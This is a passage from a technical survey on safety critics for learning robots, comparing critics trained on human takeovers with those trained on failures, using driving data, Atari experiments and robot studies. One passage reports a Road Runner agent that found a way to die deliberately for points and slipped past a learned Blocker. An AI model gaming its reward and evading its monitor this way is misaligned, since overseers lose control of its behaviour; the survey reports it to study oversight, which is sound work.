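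Overestimating danger did not reliably make agents safer. On CarButton2, FetchReach and HalfCheetah, the conservative critic had a higher average cost than the standard one, though results varied widely. Anyone reimplementing the Uncertain Safety Critic should check the sign of its conservative term. As printed, the term raises the scores of recorded actions relative to random ones, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues' term lowers them.

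A critic that better distinguishes harmful actions from safe ones can be less cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves this for an agent that subtracts λ times an overseer's penalty from the usefulness of each action. If a safe default action is always available, the λ needed to prevent harm is at most B/κ, where B is the most usefulness any action can gain over the default and κ is the margin by which the penalty separates out harmful actions. Doubling κ therefore halves the upper limit on the λ needed.

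### Why supervisors step in early, late or not at all

A takeover critic's caution comes mainly from the supervisor. Many supervisors leave a safety margin because they are told to. In a report to California's vehicle regulator, the self-driving company Waymo (2016) explains that its test drivers take control if they have any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* adds that drivers may take back control simply because they prefer to be involved.

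A supervisor's distrust of the robot raises scores even where the robot is doing well. If the supervisor on the platform took over in 40% of visits to the "near" state instead of 20%, the takeover score there would rise from 0.488 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.616, while the true risk stayed at 0.2. A dislike of odd behaviour has a narrower effect. If a supervisor interrupts every unusual detour, the critic learns to score those detours as dangerous, and an agent trained to avoid takeovers will stop trying them.

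Driving data shows how mixed these motives can be. *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of automated driving, includes takeovers prompted by other road users. It reports each episode's shortest time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. The median was 0.965 seconds in these takeovers and 2.986 seconds in ordinary interactions, so many takeovers happened when a collision was close. In others, the driver anticipated trouble and acted before any measure of risk became critical.

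Time to collision can help sort takeovers, but it can't establish that a takeover prevented a crash. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that a falling time to collision doesn't mean a collision is unavoidable, because the calculation assumes constant speeds even though the driver is braking.

Slow reactions can shift the blame from the original mistake to later steps. Waymo's trained drivers needed an average of 0.90 seconds to take control after the car alerted them to a technical failure. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 12 metres in that time. Drivers who have to notice the problem themselves probably need longer.

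The critic's most serious underestimates come from hazards the supervisor never notices. These hazards never prompt a takeover, so the critic learns to score them low, no matter how many takeovers the log contains.

### Modelling the supervisor's caution

A designer can try to separate the supervisor's caution from the danger by modelling both. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose this formula for the probability that a person stops the agent in state s:

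P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …])

Here cₜ is the danger of the agent's action t steps ahead, and the average is over possible futures under policy π, or under the policy the supervisor thinks the agent has. A larger α makes the supervisor more likely to stop the agent for the same danger, and a larger γ makes them react to danger further ahead. If α = 1 and a danger of size 1 is certain to occur 50 steps ahead, the probability of a stop at the current step is 0.5% for γ = 0.9 and 31% for γ = 0.98.

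The learning program starts with a prior belief about how dangerous the features of a situation are, then uses Bayesian inference to find danger values that explain both when the person stopped the agent and when they let it continue. Poletti and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor in a task with one goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the learning program assumes, so the test only shows that the inference works when the model of the supervisor is correct.

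To compare the formula with real people, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and mark when, if ever, they would stop it. The paper plots the results for four of the videos. In three of these, the formula predicted a time close to the volunteers' median for at least one tested value of γ. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because different videos could match different values of γ.

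Doubling α and halving all the danger values leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from a log of stops alone whether the supervisor is nervous or the robot is dangerous. Known outcomes resolve this ambiguity. On the platform, if danger is the true chance of falling at the next step, which is 0.5 at the edge and 0 at near, then α has to be about 4.6 and γ about 0.24 to reproduce takeover rates of 90% at the edge and 20% at near. This supervisor reacts strongly to immediate danger but gives little weight to danger one step further away.

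### How many takeovers prevented a collision

On the platform, 38% of the takeovers prevented a fall. Nobody can observe this share directly in a real log, but companies that test self-driving cars have estimated it by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover.

Fortune (2016) reported that test drivers in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had taken control for safety reasons 69 times in the reporting period. Google replayed these events in its simulator and concluded that the driver had prevented contact with another object in 13 of them, or 19%.

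A later count gives a far lower share. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator on board. In simulation, 27 disengagements led to contact and more than 99.9% did not, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in total. But the paper counts every switch out of automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of those were related to safety. The two shares therefore can't be compared directly, and a critic trained on every disengagement would mostly learn when operators make routine switches.

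The simulation starts at the moment of the disengagement, with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and runs the software version the car was using at the time. A program then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a collision. If the simulated car slows for a pedestrian, for example, the driver behind would probably have slowed too, but in the recording that driver had no reason to. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues replace the recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid a collision.

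That model gives one fixed response to each situation, but a slightly slower driver might have crashed. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. The results are more trustworthy for the first few seconds after a disengagement than for later ones, so they suit a critic with a short horizon.

The same data includes dangers that takeovers didn't remove. The paper lists 18 actual contacts, 17 of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator watching the road ahead may have little chance to prevent. A failure critic would train on all such events, but a takeover critic would learn nothing from them unless someone labelled them separately.

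Regulators face the same problem when they use takeovers to measure safety. The California DMV, which collects disengagement reports, has defined a narrower measure based on system failures that affect driving. Stakeholders had asked for a replacement for these reports to avoid over-reporting routine switches to manual control that have nothing to do with safety.

### Setting the threshold

The same threshold leads to different decisions with different critics. The table shows which states each critic would block on the platform, compared with a critic that knew the true risks.

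| Threshold | True risk | Takeover critic | Naive failure critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Near and edge | Near and edge | Neither |
| 0.3 | Edge | Near and edge | Neither |
| 0.6 | Neither | Edge | Neither |

With a threshold of 0.3, the takeover critic blocks the near state, although the true risk there is only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the naive failure critic blocks neither state, although both are too dangerous. Either critic can block the edge state but not the near state if its threshold is between 0.488 and 0.9 for the takeover critic, or between 0.016 and 0.05 for the naive one. The naive critic's range is narrower, so a small error in its scores would matter more.

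The starting threshold can be based on how bad a stop is compared with a failure. If a stop always prevents the failure and there will be no later chance to stop, it is worth stopping whenever the probability of failure is higher than the harm of a stop divided by the harm of a failure. If a fall is as bad as ten stops, the threshold is 0.1.

This rule is too cautious when the robot can still stop later. Suppose stopping at near always works, but stopping at the edge fails 10% of the time and the robot then falls. Blocking every visit to near takes 1,000 stops. Waiting until the edge takes 400 stops and leads to 40 falls. If one fall is as bad as ten stops, the total is equivalent to 800 stops, so waiting is better even though the risk at near is above 0.1. Blocking at near is better only if one fall is worse than 15 stops.

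A low threshold can also trap the robot. Wang and colleagues found that when an obstacle lay between their robot and its target, the task policy drove the robot forward and the recovery policy drove it back, so it moved back and forth at the edge of the blocked area. This sometimes continued after training. To address this, they rewarded the task policy for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's in risky states. When they tested the task policy without the recovery policy, its safety cost was 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the form of the added reward, compared with 8.0 for a task policy trained without that reward. The task reward fell only slightly.

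### Recalibrating takeover scores

A designer can convert takeover scores into failure risks with a small set of episodes whose outcomes are known. The supervisor must not intervene in these episodes, so they should take place in simulation or where a failure would do little damage. They should also cover the whole range of scores.

Suppose the robot starts 50 times at near and 50 times at the edge, above a soft mat, and falls 10 and 25 times. The designer can then fit a curve from scores to risks. A common choice works with log-odds, where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

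log-odds(risk) = a + b × log-odds(takeover score)

With a = −1.36 and b = 0.62, the curve passes through both points, converting a takeover score of 0.488 to a risk of 0.2 and a score of 0.9 to a risk of 0.5. A risk of 0.3 corresponds to a takeover score of about 0.70, so a designer who wants to block risks above 0.3 should set the takeover critic's threshold there. A risk of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 0.20, but this estimate is less reliable because it lies outside the range of the test episodes.

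Small samples leave the risk estimate uncertain. With 10 falls in 50 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the risk at near runs from about 11% to 33%, so the designer can't be sure the risk is below 0.3.

If letting the robot fail is unacceptable, the designer can instead estimate the share of takeovers that prevented a failure separately for each situation. The right share is 50% for takeovers at the edge and 20% for those at near, which gives estimated risks of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 at the edge and 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.2 at near. Applying the overall share of 38% to the edge would give a risk of only 0.05 + 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.39, so a threshold of 0.4 would allow an action with a true risk of 0.5.

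Recalibration with a rising curve changes the scores but not their order. If a supervisor often interrupts a harmless detour and never notices a wet floor, the detour will still score higher than the wet floor after recalibration. Correcting that requires new labels for those situations. For example, in a monitor for language-model agents, *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns recurring false alarms into rules about when an apparent violation is harmless, and discards any rule that would also excuse a known violation it is checked against.

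## How much data and human time each critic needs

Correcting a critic's scores takes extra episodes, failures or human effort, and so does training the critic in the first place. A designer has four budgets to plan:

- *Agent steps* are the actions the robot or simulated agent carries out while collecting data. They cost robot time and wear, or computing time in simulation.
- *Failures suffered* cost damage and resets.
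- *Takeovers* cost the supervisor effort and interrupt the agent's own practice.
- *Human attention* is the time people spend watching, driving, resetting and labelling.

Hours are a sensible measure of human attention. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares two kinds of human feedback by the time people spent giving it, because choosing between options takes longer than giving a single label. Similarly, a count of takeovers is misleading because it leaves out the time people spend watching between them.

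Reducing human time, robot steps or failures usually increases at least one of the others. An attentive supervisor can prevent failures but must watch for hours, while a robot that practises alone above a soft mat needs little human time but many steps and falls. Recovery RL needed only 1,000 offline transitions on one task, but only because the researchers caused failures on purpose. FARL's demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, and LaND's 1,926 takeovers took six hours of following a robot along the sidewalk.

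### Counting rare events

Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes and its supervisor takes over once in 20. Collecting 30 failures takes about 30,000 episodes, while 30 takeovers take about 600. Even without a supervisor to prevent failures, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 600 episodes.

Thirty examples give only a rough estimate of the overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about a third below the estimate to 43% above it. A critic also has to learn which situations lead to the event, and Shithil and Liu's critic was still becoming more certain as the number of examples of a single kind of failure rose from 100 to 200.

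If an episode lasts a minute, the takeover critic's 600 supervised episodes take 10 hours of watching, and the failure critic's 30,000 episodes take 500 hours of robot time, or three weeks without a break. If sensors can detect failures and the robot can safely run alone, people only have to reset it after each failure. At 10 minutes per reset, 30 failures take 5 hours. The failure critic then needs half as much human time as the takeover critic, but 50 times as many steps and 30 accidents. If someone also has to watch for failures, it needs over 500 hours of human time.

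The 30 takeovers may also contain less information than they seem to. If the robot would fail once in 1,000 episodes on its own, 600 episodes would include 0.6 failures on average, so at most 2% of the takeovers could have prevented one. The rest can still be useful if they happened in riskier situations than usual, but the critic then relies on the supervisor's judgement, and 600 episodes are too few to check that judgement.

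The takeovers are more useful if the failure rate of one in 1,000 applies only while the supervisor is present, because the robot might then fail much more often when alone. When Google replayed its drivers' safety-related takeovers, it found that 19% had prevented contact. At that rate, collecting 30 takeovers that prevented a failure would take about 160 takeovers and 3,200 episodes, about a tenth of the 30,000 episodes a failure critic needs.

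Takeovers also become rarer as the agent improves. Suppose the rate halves after every 10 takeovers, from one in 20 episodes to one in 40 and then one in 80. Collecting 30 takeovers then takes 1,400 episodes, instead of the 600 it would take if the rate stayed at one in 20. With one-minute episodes, the supervisor watches for 20 minutes per takeover at first and 80 by the end. Failures become rarer too, but waiting for them takes little human time if the robot can run unattended.

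### HIRL: watching Atari games for four hours

One way to limit how long a human must watch the agent is to train a program to replace the supervisor. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with HIRL on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). Since nothing in an Atari game is dangerous, they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

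For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The program recorded every proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions, and set its threshold low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting more false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

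Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. Agents can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to do this by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer, and the Blocker failed to stop it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. This suggests that checking old labels can be a better use of human time than collecting new ones.

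Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time required:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which took 4.4 hours to collect. But the agent soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and attempted only about one in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or eight hours a day for almost a year. They also estimate that overseeing an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can walk off ledges in many rooms, would take at least a year.

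Collecting takeovers therefore takes less human time when the agent is clumsy. Saunders and colleagues suggest making agents seek out catastrophes early in training, when a person is there to block them. This resembles Recovery RL's staged failures and has the same weakness, which is that a better agent may make different mistakes later.

### Seven minutes of supervision on real robots

More recent methods need far less supervision to train a policy. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used PVP4Real to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without a reward function or pretraining. The value network learned from takeovers as in PVP4Real's predecessor, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), but the policy also learned to copy the human's actions.

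Each run lasted 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. In one task, a robot used camera and depth images to drive along a corridor without hitting anything. The researchers compared the robot's learned policy with one that only imitated about 2,000 steps of human driving, and ran 20 trials of each test.

| Corridor test | Imitation | PVP4Real |
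|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, the robots had to follow a person. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with a sharp turn that nobody had shown it during training. The imitation policy failed every sharp turn.

These results show how little human time a policy can need, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether the value network could predict takeovers or collisions. Rare hazards are also unlikely to arise by chance in seven minutes. One that occurs once an hour on average has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The researchers partly avoided this problem by having people walk into the robot's path during training, so the robot could practise emergency stops.

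### Letting the robot ask for help

The supervisor still has to watch for the full seven minutes. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to avoid most of this watching by letting the agent decide when it needs help. The expert supervises the first two episodes as usual. A critic then learns to score the expert's actions −1 and the agent's actions +1 wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. As in PVP4Real, a recursion spreads the scores to other steps, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without the recursion, success on the driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

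The agent hands control to the expert when its proposed action gets a higher score from the critic than 95% of the actions it would choose in states from its own past driving. It takes back control when its action is close enough to the expert's. The critic's score therefore measures disagreement with the expert, and reflects danger only indirectly.

Cai and colleagues limited every method to 2,000 steps that required the expert's attention. When the expert decides when to intervene, every step counts toward this limit. When the agent decides, except in the first two episodes, only steps with the expert in control count. The table shows the results in a driving simulator. With ThriftyDAgger, the agent requests help when it is uncertain.

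| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The new method made better use of the expert's attention, but it needed almost five times as much expert driving as PVP and nearly four times as many agent steps. The agent drove about 5,800 steps itself, mostly without supervision, so nobody was ready to stop it if it failed to detect a danger.

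The saving in human time may also be smaller with real people, because the experts in these experiments were neural networks, which can take over instantly. A person called away from other work would need time to understand the situation, and a person who had to stay ready at the controls would save little time.

### Letting a program intervene

A program can also reduce human effort by carrying out most of the interventions. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates how close a robot arm is to finishing its task. If the estimate stops rising, the program looks up a more promising situation from earlier recordings, and a recovery policy steers the arm towards it. A person can still take over when this doesn't work.

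Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to intervene while the robot is training. It chooses between three controllers: the robot's own policy, one that steers the robot back to a recorded demonstration, and CodePolicy, which plans a sequence of movements from the estimated positions of objects. Occasionally, it lets the robot's policy run without help to check how much the policy has improved.

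Both methods build on HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot during off-policy training. Each paper reports averages over five tasks on a real arm.

| Source | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
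| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Rates of human control are hard to compare across papers. Two papers tested HIL-SERL on a whiteboard-wiping task with the same model of arm, but a human controlled the arm for 30.5% of the steps in one and 63.1% in the other. The operator's habits and details of the set-up may affect the rate as much as the method does.

The longest UniIntervene++ run, on a ring-moving task, lasted 131 minutes. A human controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but someone presumably had to be ready to take over throughout the run. The percentage excludes that standby time and the work of building CodePolicy. The robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested without CodePolicy.

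Both methods also produce fewer labels for training a takeover critic. In around 82,000 steps, the ring run would have included only about 250 steps of human control, spread over an unknown number of takeovers. The program intervened often, in 56% of steps on average across the five tasks, but those interventions reflect the program's decisions rather than a person's. A designer who needs both a low human workload and a critic trained on human takeovers may have to collect the takeovers first.

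### UniIntervene's failure-predictor baseline

One comparison in UniIntervene seems to favour takeovers over failures as training data. The baseline with a failure predictor succeeded less often than UniIntervene and needed more human control. Deng and colleagues attribute this to some failures being hard to see on camera, and report that the predictor's F1 score was only 0.33 on inserting a memory module and 0.25 on folding a towel.

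F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real events that trigger an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 is perfect. A score of 0.33 could mean that a third of the alarms were correct and the predictor caught a third of the events, or that it caught 90% of the events but only 20% of its alarms were correct. The first predictor would be dangerous to rely on, while the second would mostly be annoying. F1 also depends on the chosen threshold and doesn't measure whether the predictor's scores match real probabilities.

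UniIntervene's own F1 was 0.88 on two tasks that included the memory module. But its trigger learned from rule-based labels that mark where estimated progress falls, levels off or drops suddenly, not from human takeovers. The researchers appear to have used the same kind of label to calculate F1. If so, the failure predictor scored low partly because it was predicting something else.

The models were also very different. The failure predictor was a small image classifier that took two frames from each of two cameras, along with recent progress estimates. UniIntervene used a vision-language model with two billion parameters and learned to predict what the robot would see next. The two methods also had different recovery policies. The baseline isn't a close copy of FARL, since FARL predicts failures with a world model.

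An ablation in the same paper suggests that these other differences matter a lot. When Deng and colleagues removed the part that tracks progress over time, UniIntervene's F1 fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, so most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.33 must have another cause. The comparison shows that one complete system worked better than another, but a designer can't use it to decide whether to train on failures or takeovers.

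### No comparison on equal budgets

No published experiment appears to train the same critic on failures and on takeovers, with the same budget for each, and test both versions on real failures. The closest is *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), which trains a mistake detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. A person marked mistakes in recorded episodes by hand. The researchers then trained the detector either on these labels alone or on these plus labels from a log of 333 takeovers, using the same training recipe.

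The operators reacted late, so the researchers moved the start of each takeover label 1.5 seconds earlier. They also left the preceding 3.5 seconds out of the detector's training because they couldn't tell whether the robot was already going wrong. They tested both detectors on 24 other episodes, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of normal frames.

| Measure | Manual labels | Manual and takeover labels |
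|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes detected before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning time | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

The improvement is large, and the takeover labels required no extra annotation because the robot's controls recorded them. But the second detector had more data, so the experiment doesn't show that a takeover label is more useful than a manual one. The test also counted takeovers as the mistakes to detect, which favours a detector trained on takeovers. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures agreement with the operator rather than with an independent definition of failure.

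Takeovers also have timestamps, whereas a failed episode may only have a label for its final outcome. Timing information can matter more than the number of episodes. *FailureSpot* (2026) varied the number of episodes labelled only as a whole and the share with the exact moment of failure marked. Increasing either improved its failure detector, but marking the moment of failure helped substantially more.

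*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare breakdown of how much human time such labels take. One person marked when the failure began in 753 simulated episodes, then took over from a robot policy 2,823 times to show how to recover. The marking took 5.4 hours, or about 26 seconds per episode, and the takeovers took 14 hours, or about 18 seconds per attempt. Neither figure includes the time spent finding the failures. The researchers ran 11,190 simulated episodes to get 1,805 usable failures, which on a real robot would have meant at least 1,805 resets. The 14 hours also exclude time spent watching for something to go wrong, because a program chose when each takeover began.

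## Reusing a critic on a new policy, task or supervisor

Because labels are expensive, a designer will want to reuse a critic instead of training a new one whenever the policy, task or supervisor changes. In the platform example, a failure critic that treats takeovers as censored scores the near state 0.2, and the takeover critic scores it 0.488. These scores stay the same until someone retrains the critics, but the correct values depend on what has changed.

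| Change | Risk of a fall from near, with nobody supervising | Probability of a takeover from near |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.488 |
| New policy: the robot goes to the edge half as often | 0.1 | 0.344 |
| New task: the robot always has to go to the edge | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| New dynamics: a slippery edge raises the chance of falling there to 0.8, and the supervisor doesn't notice | 0.32 | 0.488 |
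| New supervisor: they take over in 50% of visits to the edge instead of 90% | 0.2 | 0.36 |

A new supervisor is the only change that leaves the failure critic's score correct, even though the definition of a fall stays the same throughout. The takeover critic's score stays correct only when the edge becomes slippery, and even then it doesn't reflect the extra danger.

### SQRL: learning to be safe before learning the task

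In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues proposed SQRL, a method that transfers a safety critic from one task to another. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or with a robot that moves slowly. It then learns the real task while the critic blocks dangerous actions. The two tasks can differ in their rewards, starting states and dynamics, but they share a failure signal, such as whether the robot has fallen.

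During pretraining, the agent learns with SAC, which rewards varied actions and so exposes it to many kinds of failure. Every so often it runs a few episodes in which the critic blocks actions that score above the threshold, and the critic learns from these episodes. The program looks for actions that score just below the threshold, since they are the most informative about where danger begins. The designer also tunes γ and the threshold during pretraining, because testing bad settings on the real task would be unsafe.

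In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the agent draws several candidate actions at each step and discards those that score too high. It picks one of the rest, favouring actions that are more probable under its policy. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest score. In the experiments, these lowest-scoring actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

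### Why old data makes the critic pessimistic

Reckless early experience can inflate a critic's scores. Suppose half of the recorded visits to the edge come from an early policy that fell 80% of the time, and half from the current policy, which falls 10% of the time. A critic trained on all these visits scores the edge 0.45 and the near state 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The current policy's true risk at the near state is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so a threshold of 0.1 would block a reasonably safe action.

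Discarding all the risky data would leave the critic with no failures to learn from. SQRL's fresh, constrained episodes still contain some failures, and the labels on those episodes reflect what happens when the filter is on. In a test on a four-legged robot, training on fresh episodes led to fewer falls on average during pretraining and significantly more reward during fine-tuning.

In theory, the next action a′ in the recursion should come from the constrained policy. But an untrained critic predicts that most actions will fail, so filtering with it would reject many safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore sampled a′ from the unfiltered policy in their implementation, although the loss printed in the paper takes a′ from the recorded data. On a supervised log, the implementation would follow Safe Sarsa's rule, while the printed loss would have the same error as Sarsa.

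### What SQRL's guarantee assumes

SQRL's main theorem concludes that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below the threshold ε. It relies on four assumptions, which the researchers used for the analysis but did not enforce in the experiments:

- The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Every action has either no chance of leading directly to a failure or a chance greater than ε.
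- The pretraining data covers every state and action that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
- Every safe state offers at least one safe action.

The third assumption, coverage, is hard to meet because the agent changes tasks to do something new. The critic then has to extrapolate to inputs its training data doesn't cover, a problem Srinivasan and colleagues leave for future work.

The second assumption excludes small risks that add up, but real robots take many such risks. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an immediate fall, and the old policy would take no further risks afterwards. With γ = 1, the critic scores the action 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the action is allowed. A new policy that takes this action at each of 20 steps falls 64% of the time, even though every step scores below the threshold.

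Updating the critic for each new policy would raise these scores. A corollary in the paper assumes such updates, but the printed fine-tuning procedure updates only the policy and the weights of its penalties. The critic also estimates risk under the pretraining dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes in dynamics, such as a change in friction.

### How well SQRL transferred

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent could reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. Random noise in its movements made the bridge risky. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the longer route, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. During fine-tuning it fell into the lava about 1% of the time.

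The listed discount for this environment is 0.65, so an inevitable fall scores 0.18 four steps ahead and 0.05 seven steps ahead. The higher threshold therefore blocks an inevitable fall only when it is at most three steps away, while the lower one blocks it up to six steps away. Changing the threshold changes both how much risk the agent accepts and how early the critic can block a fall.

In the second environment, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often when trained with the same algorithm but no safety critic. In another version, the target speed stayed at 0.3 but foot friction rose by 25%, and the method reportedly still worked. This is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover that change, though the change was moderate and affected only one physical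 property.

In the third environment, a robot hand practised turning a cube a quarter turn, then had to turn it an extra eighth of a full turn. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC without a critic performed the task better. The researchers describe the constrained policy as overly cautious here. The larger turn probably required hand positions that were rare in pretraining, which may be part of the reason.

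### A new policy in the same task

A critic is easiest to reuse when its labels depend only on the action, not on what the policy does later. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues trained HIRL's Blocker on one agent's blocked actions, then reused it to supervise agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm. They also tried it on an agent they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

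This is the clearest success in transferring a classifier trained on human interventions, but the conditions were favourable. The supervisors applied a fixed rule about the paddle's position, and the agent could always avoid the catastrophe by moving up at the last moment, so blocking did not require predicting its later behaviour. In Road Runner, where deaths took more varied forms, an early Blocker failed when the agent adopted a new strategy.

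People's takeovers are harder to predict when nobody gives them a rule for when to intervene. In a user study for *MILE* (2025), a method that models when and how people intervene, participants could take over from a real robot whenever they liked and were in control 30–40% of the time. The researchers retrained the robot's policy between rounds. MILE predicted takeovers in the current round better than a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. The two predictors differed both in design and in how they handled policy changes, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a new policy.

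A new policy can also change the supervisor's behaviour. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a target-tracking task. Their trust fell after the robot failed to collect an object or after they interrupted it, and it could rise when the robot asked for help. Someone who has just watched an old policy fail may therefore take over early from a better one, so the first takeovers from a new policy may partly reflect distrust of the old one.

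### A new task

A new task can keep the same definition of failure but make dangerous situations more common. It can also change the definition, for example when a robot that has learned not to topple blocks is asked to clear them away. The designer then needs new labels, and the old critic would prevent actions that the task requires.

*SAFE* (2025) tests whether a failure detector works on tasks missing from its training data. The detector monitors vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions. It takes the policy's internal features as input, because the researchers found that these features look similar across tasks in failing episodes. In one simulated benchmark, they trained the detector on seven tasks and held out three. On a real robot, they held out three of 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures.

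The main measure is the probability that a random failed episode gets a higher score than a random successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the simulated benchmarks.

| Detector | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 82% | 77% |
| Cosine distance to recorded successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
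| Mahalanobis distance to recorded successes and failures | 80% | 67% |

All four detectors look equally good on familiar tasks, but only SAFE's two versions do nearly as well on new ones. In one benchmark, the Mahalanobis detector fell from 88% on familiar tasks to 53% on new ones. A designer who tests only on familiar tasks could easily choose the wrong detector.

A critic's alarm threshold is harder to transfer than its ranking. SAFE sets its threshold using successful episodes from familiar tasks, to limit the share of successes that trigger an alarm. This limit holds only if new episodes come from the same distribution, which a new task can change. The result is also only indirect evidence about safety critics, because SAFE predicts whether the robot will complete its task, so a missed grasp may count as a failure while a vase broken along the way may not.

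Useful warning signs can vary between tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals in its failure detector. One worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, and the other when it kept retrying the same action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

The evidence is weaker for critics trained on takeovers. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) suggests that a blocker trained to stop a robot from knocking things over could protect it while it learns new tasks. This is plausible if the supervisor intervenes only to protect objects, but the paper presents it as a possible benefit, not an experimental result. The labels depend on the task if supervisors intervene when the robot stalls, as they did in *Q-OIL*. A robot that stands still makes no progress on delivering a parcel, but standing still may be right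 when its task is to hold a door open.

### New dynamics or surroundings

When the dynamics change, the same states may count as failures while different actions lead to them. *MESA* prepares a critic for such changes by *meta-learning*, which means training it to adapt quickly. The method starts with logs from several environments with different dynamics. For each environment i, it takes one training step from the critic's shared parameters ψ:

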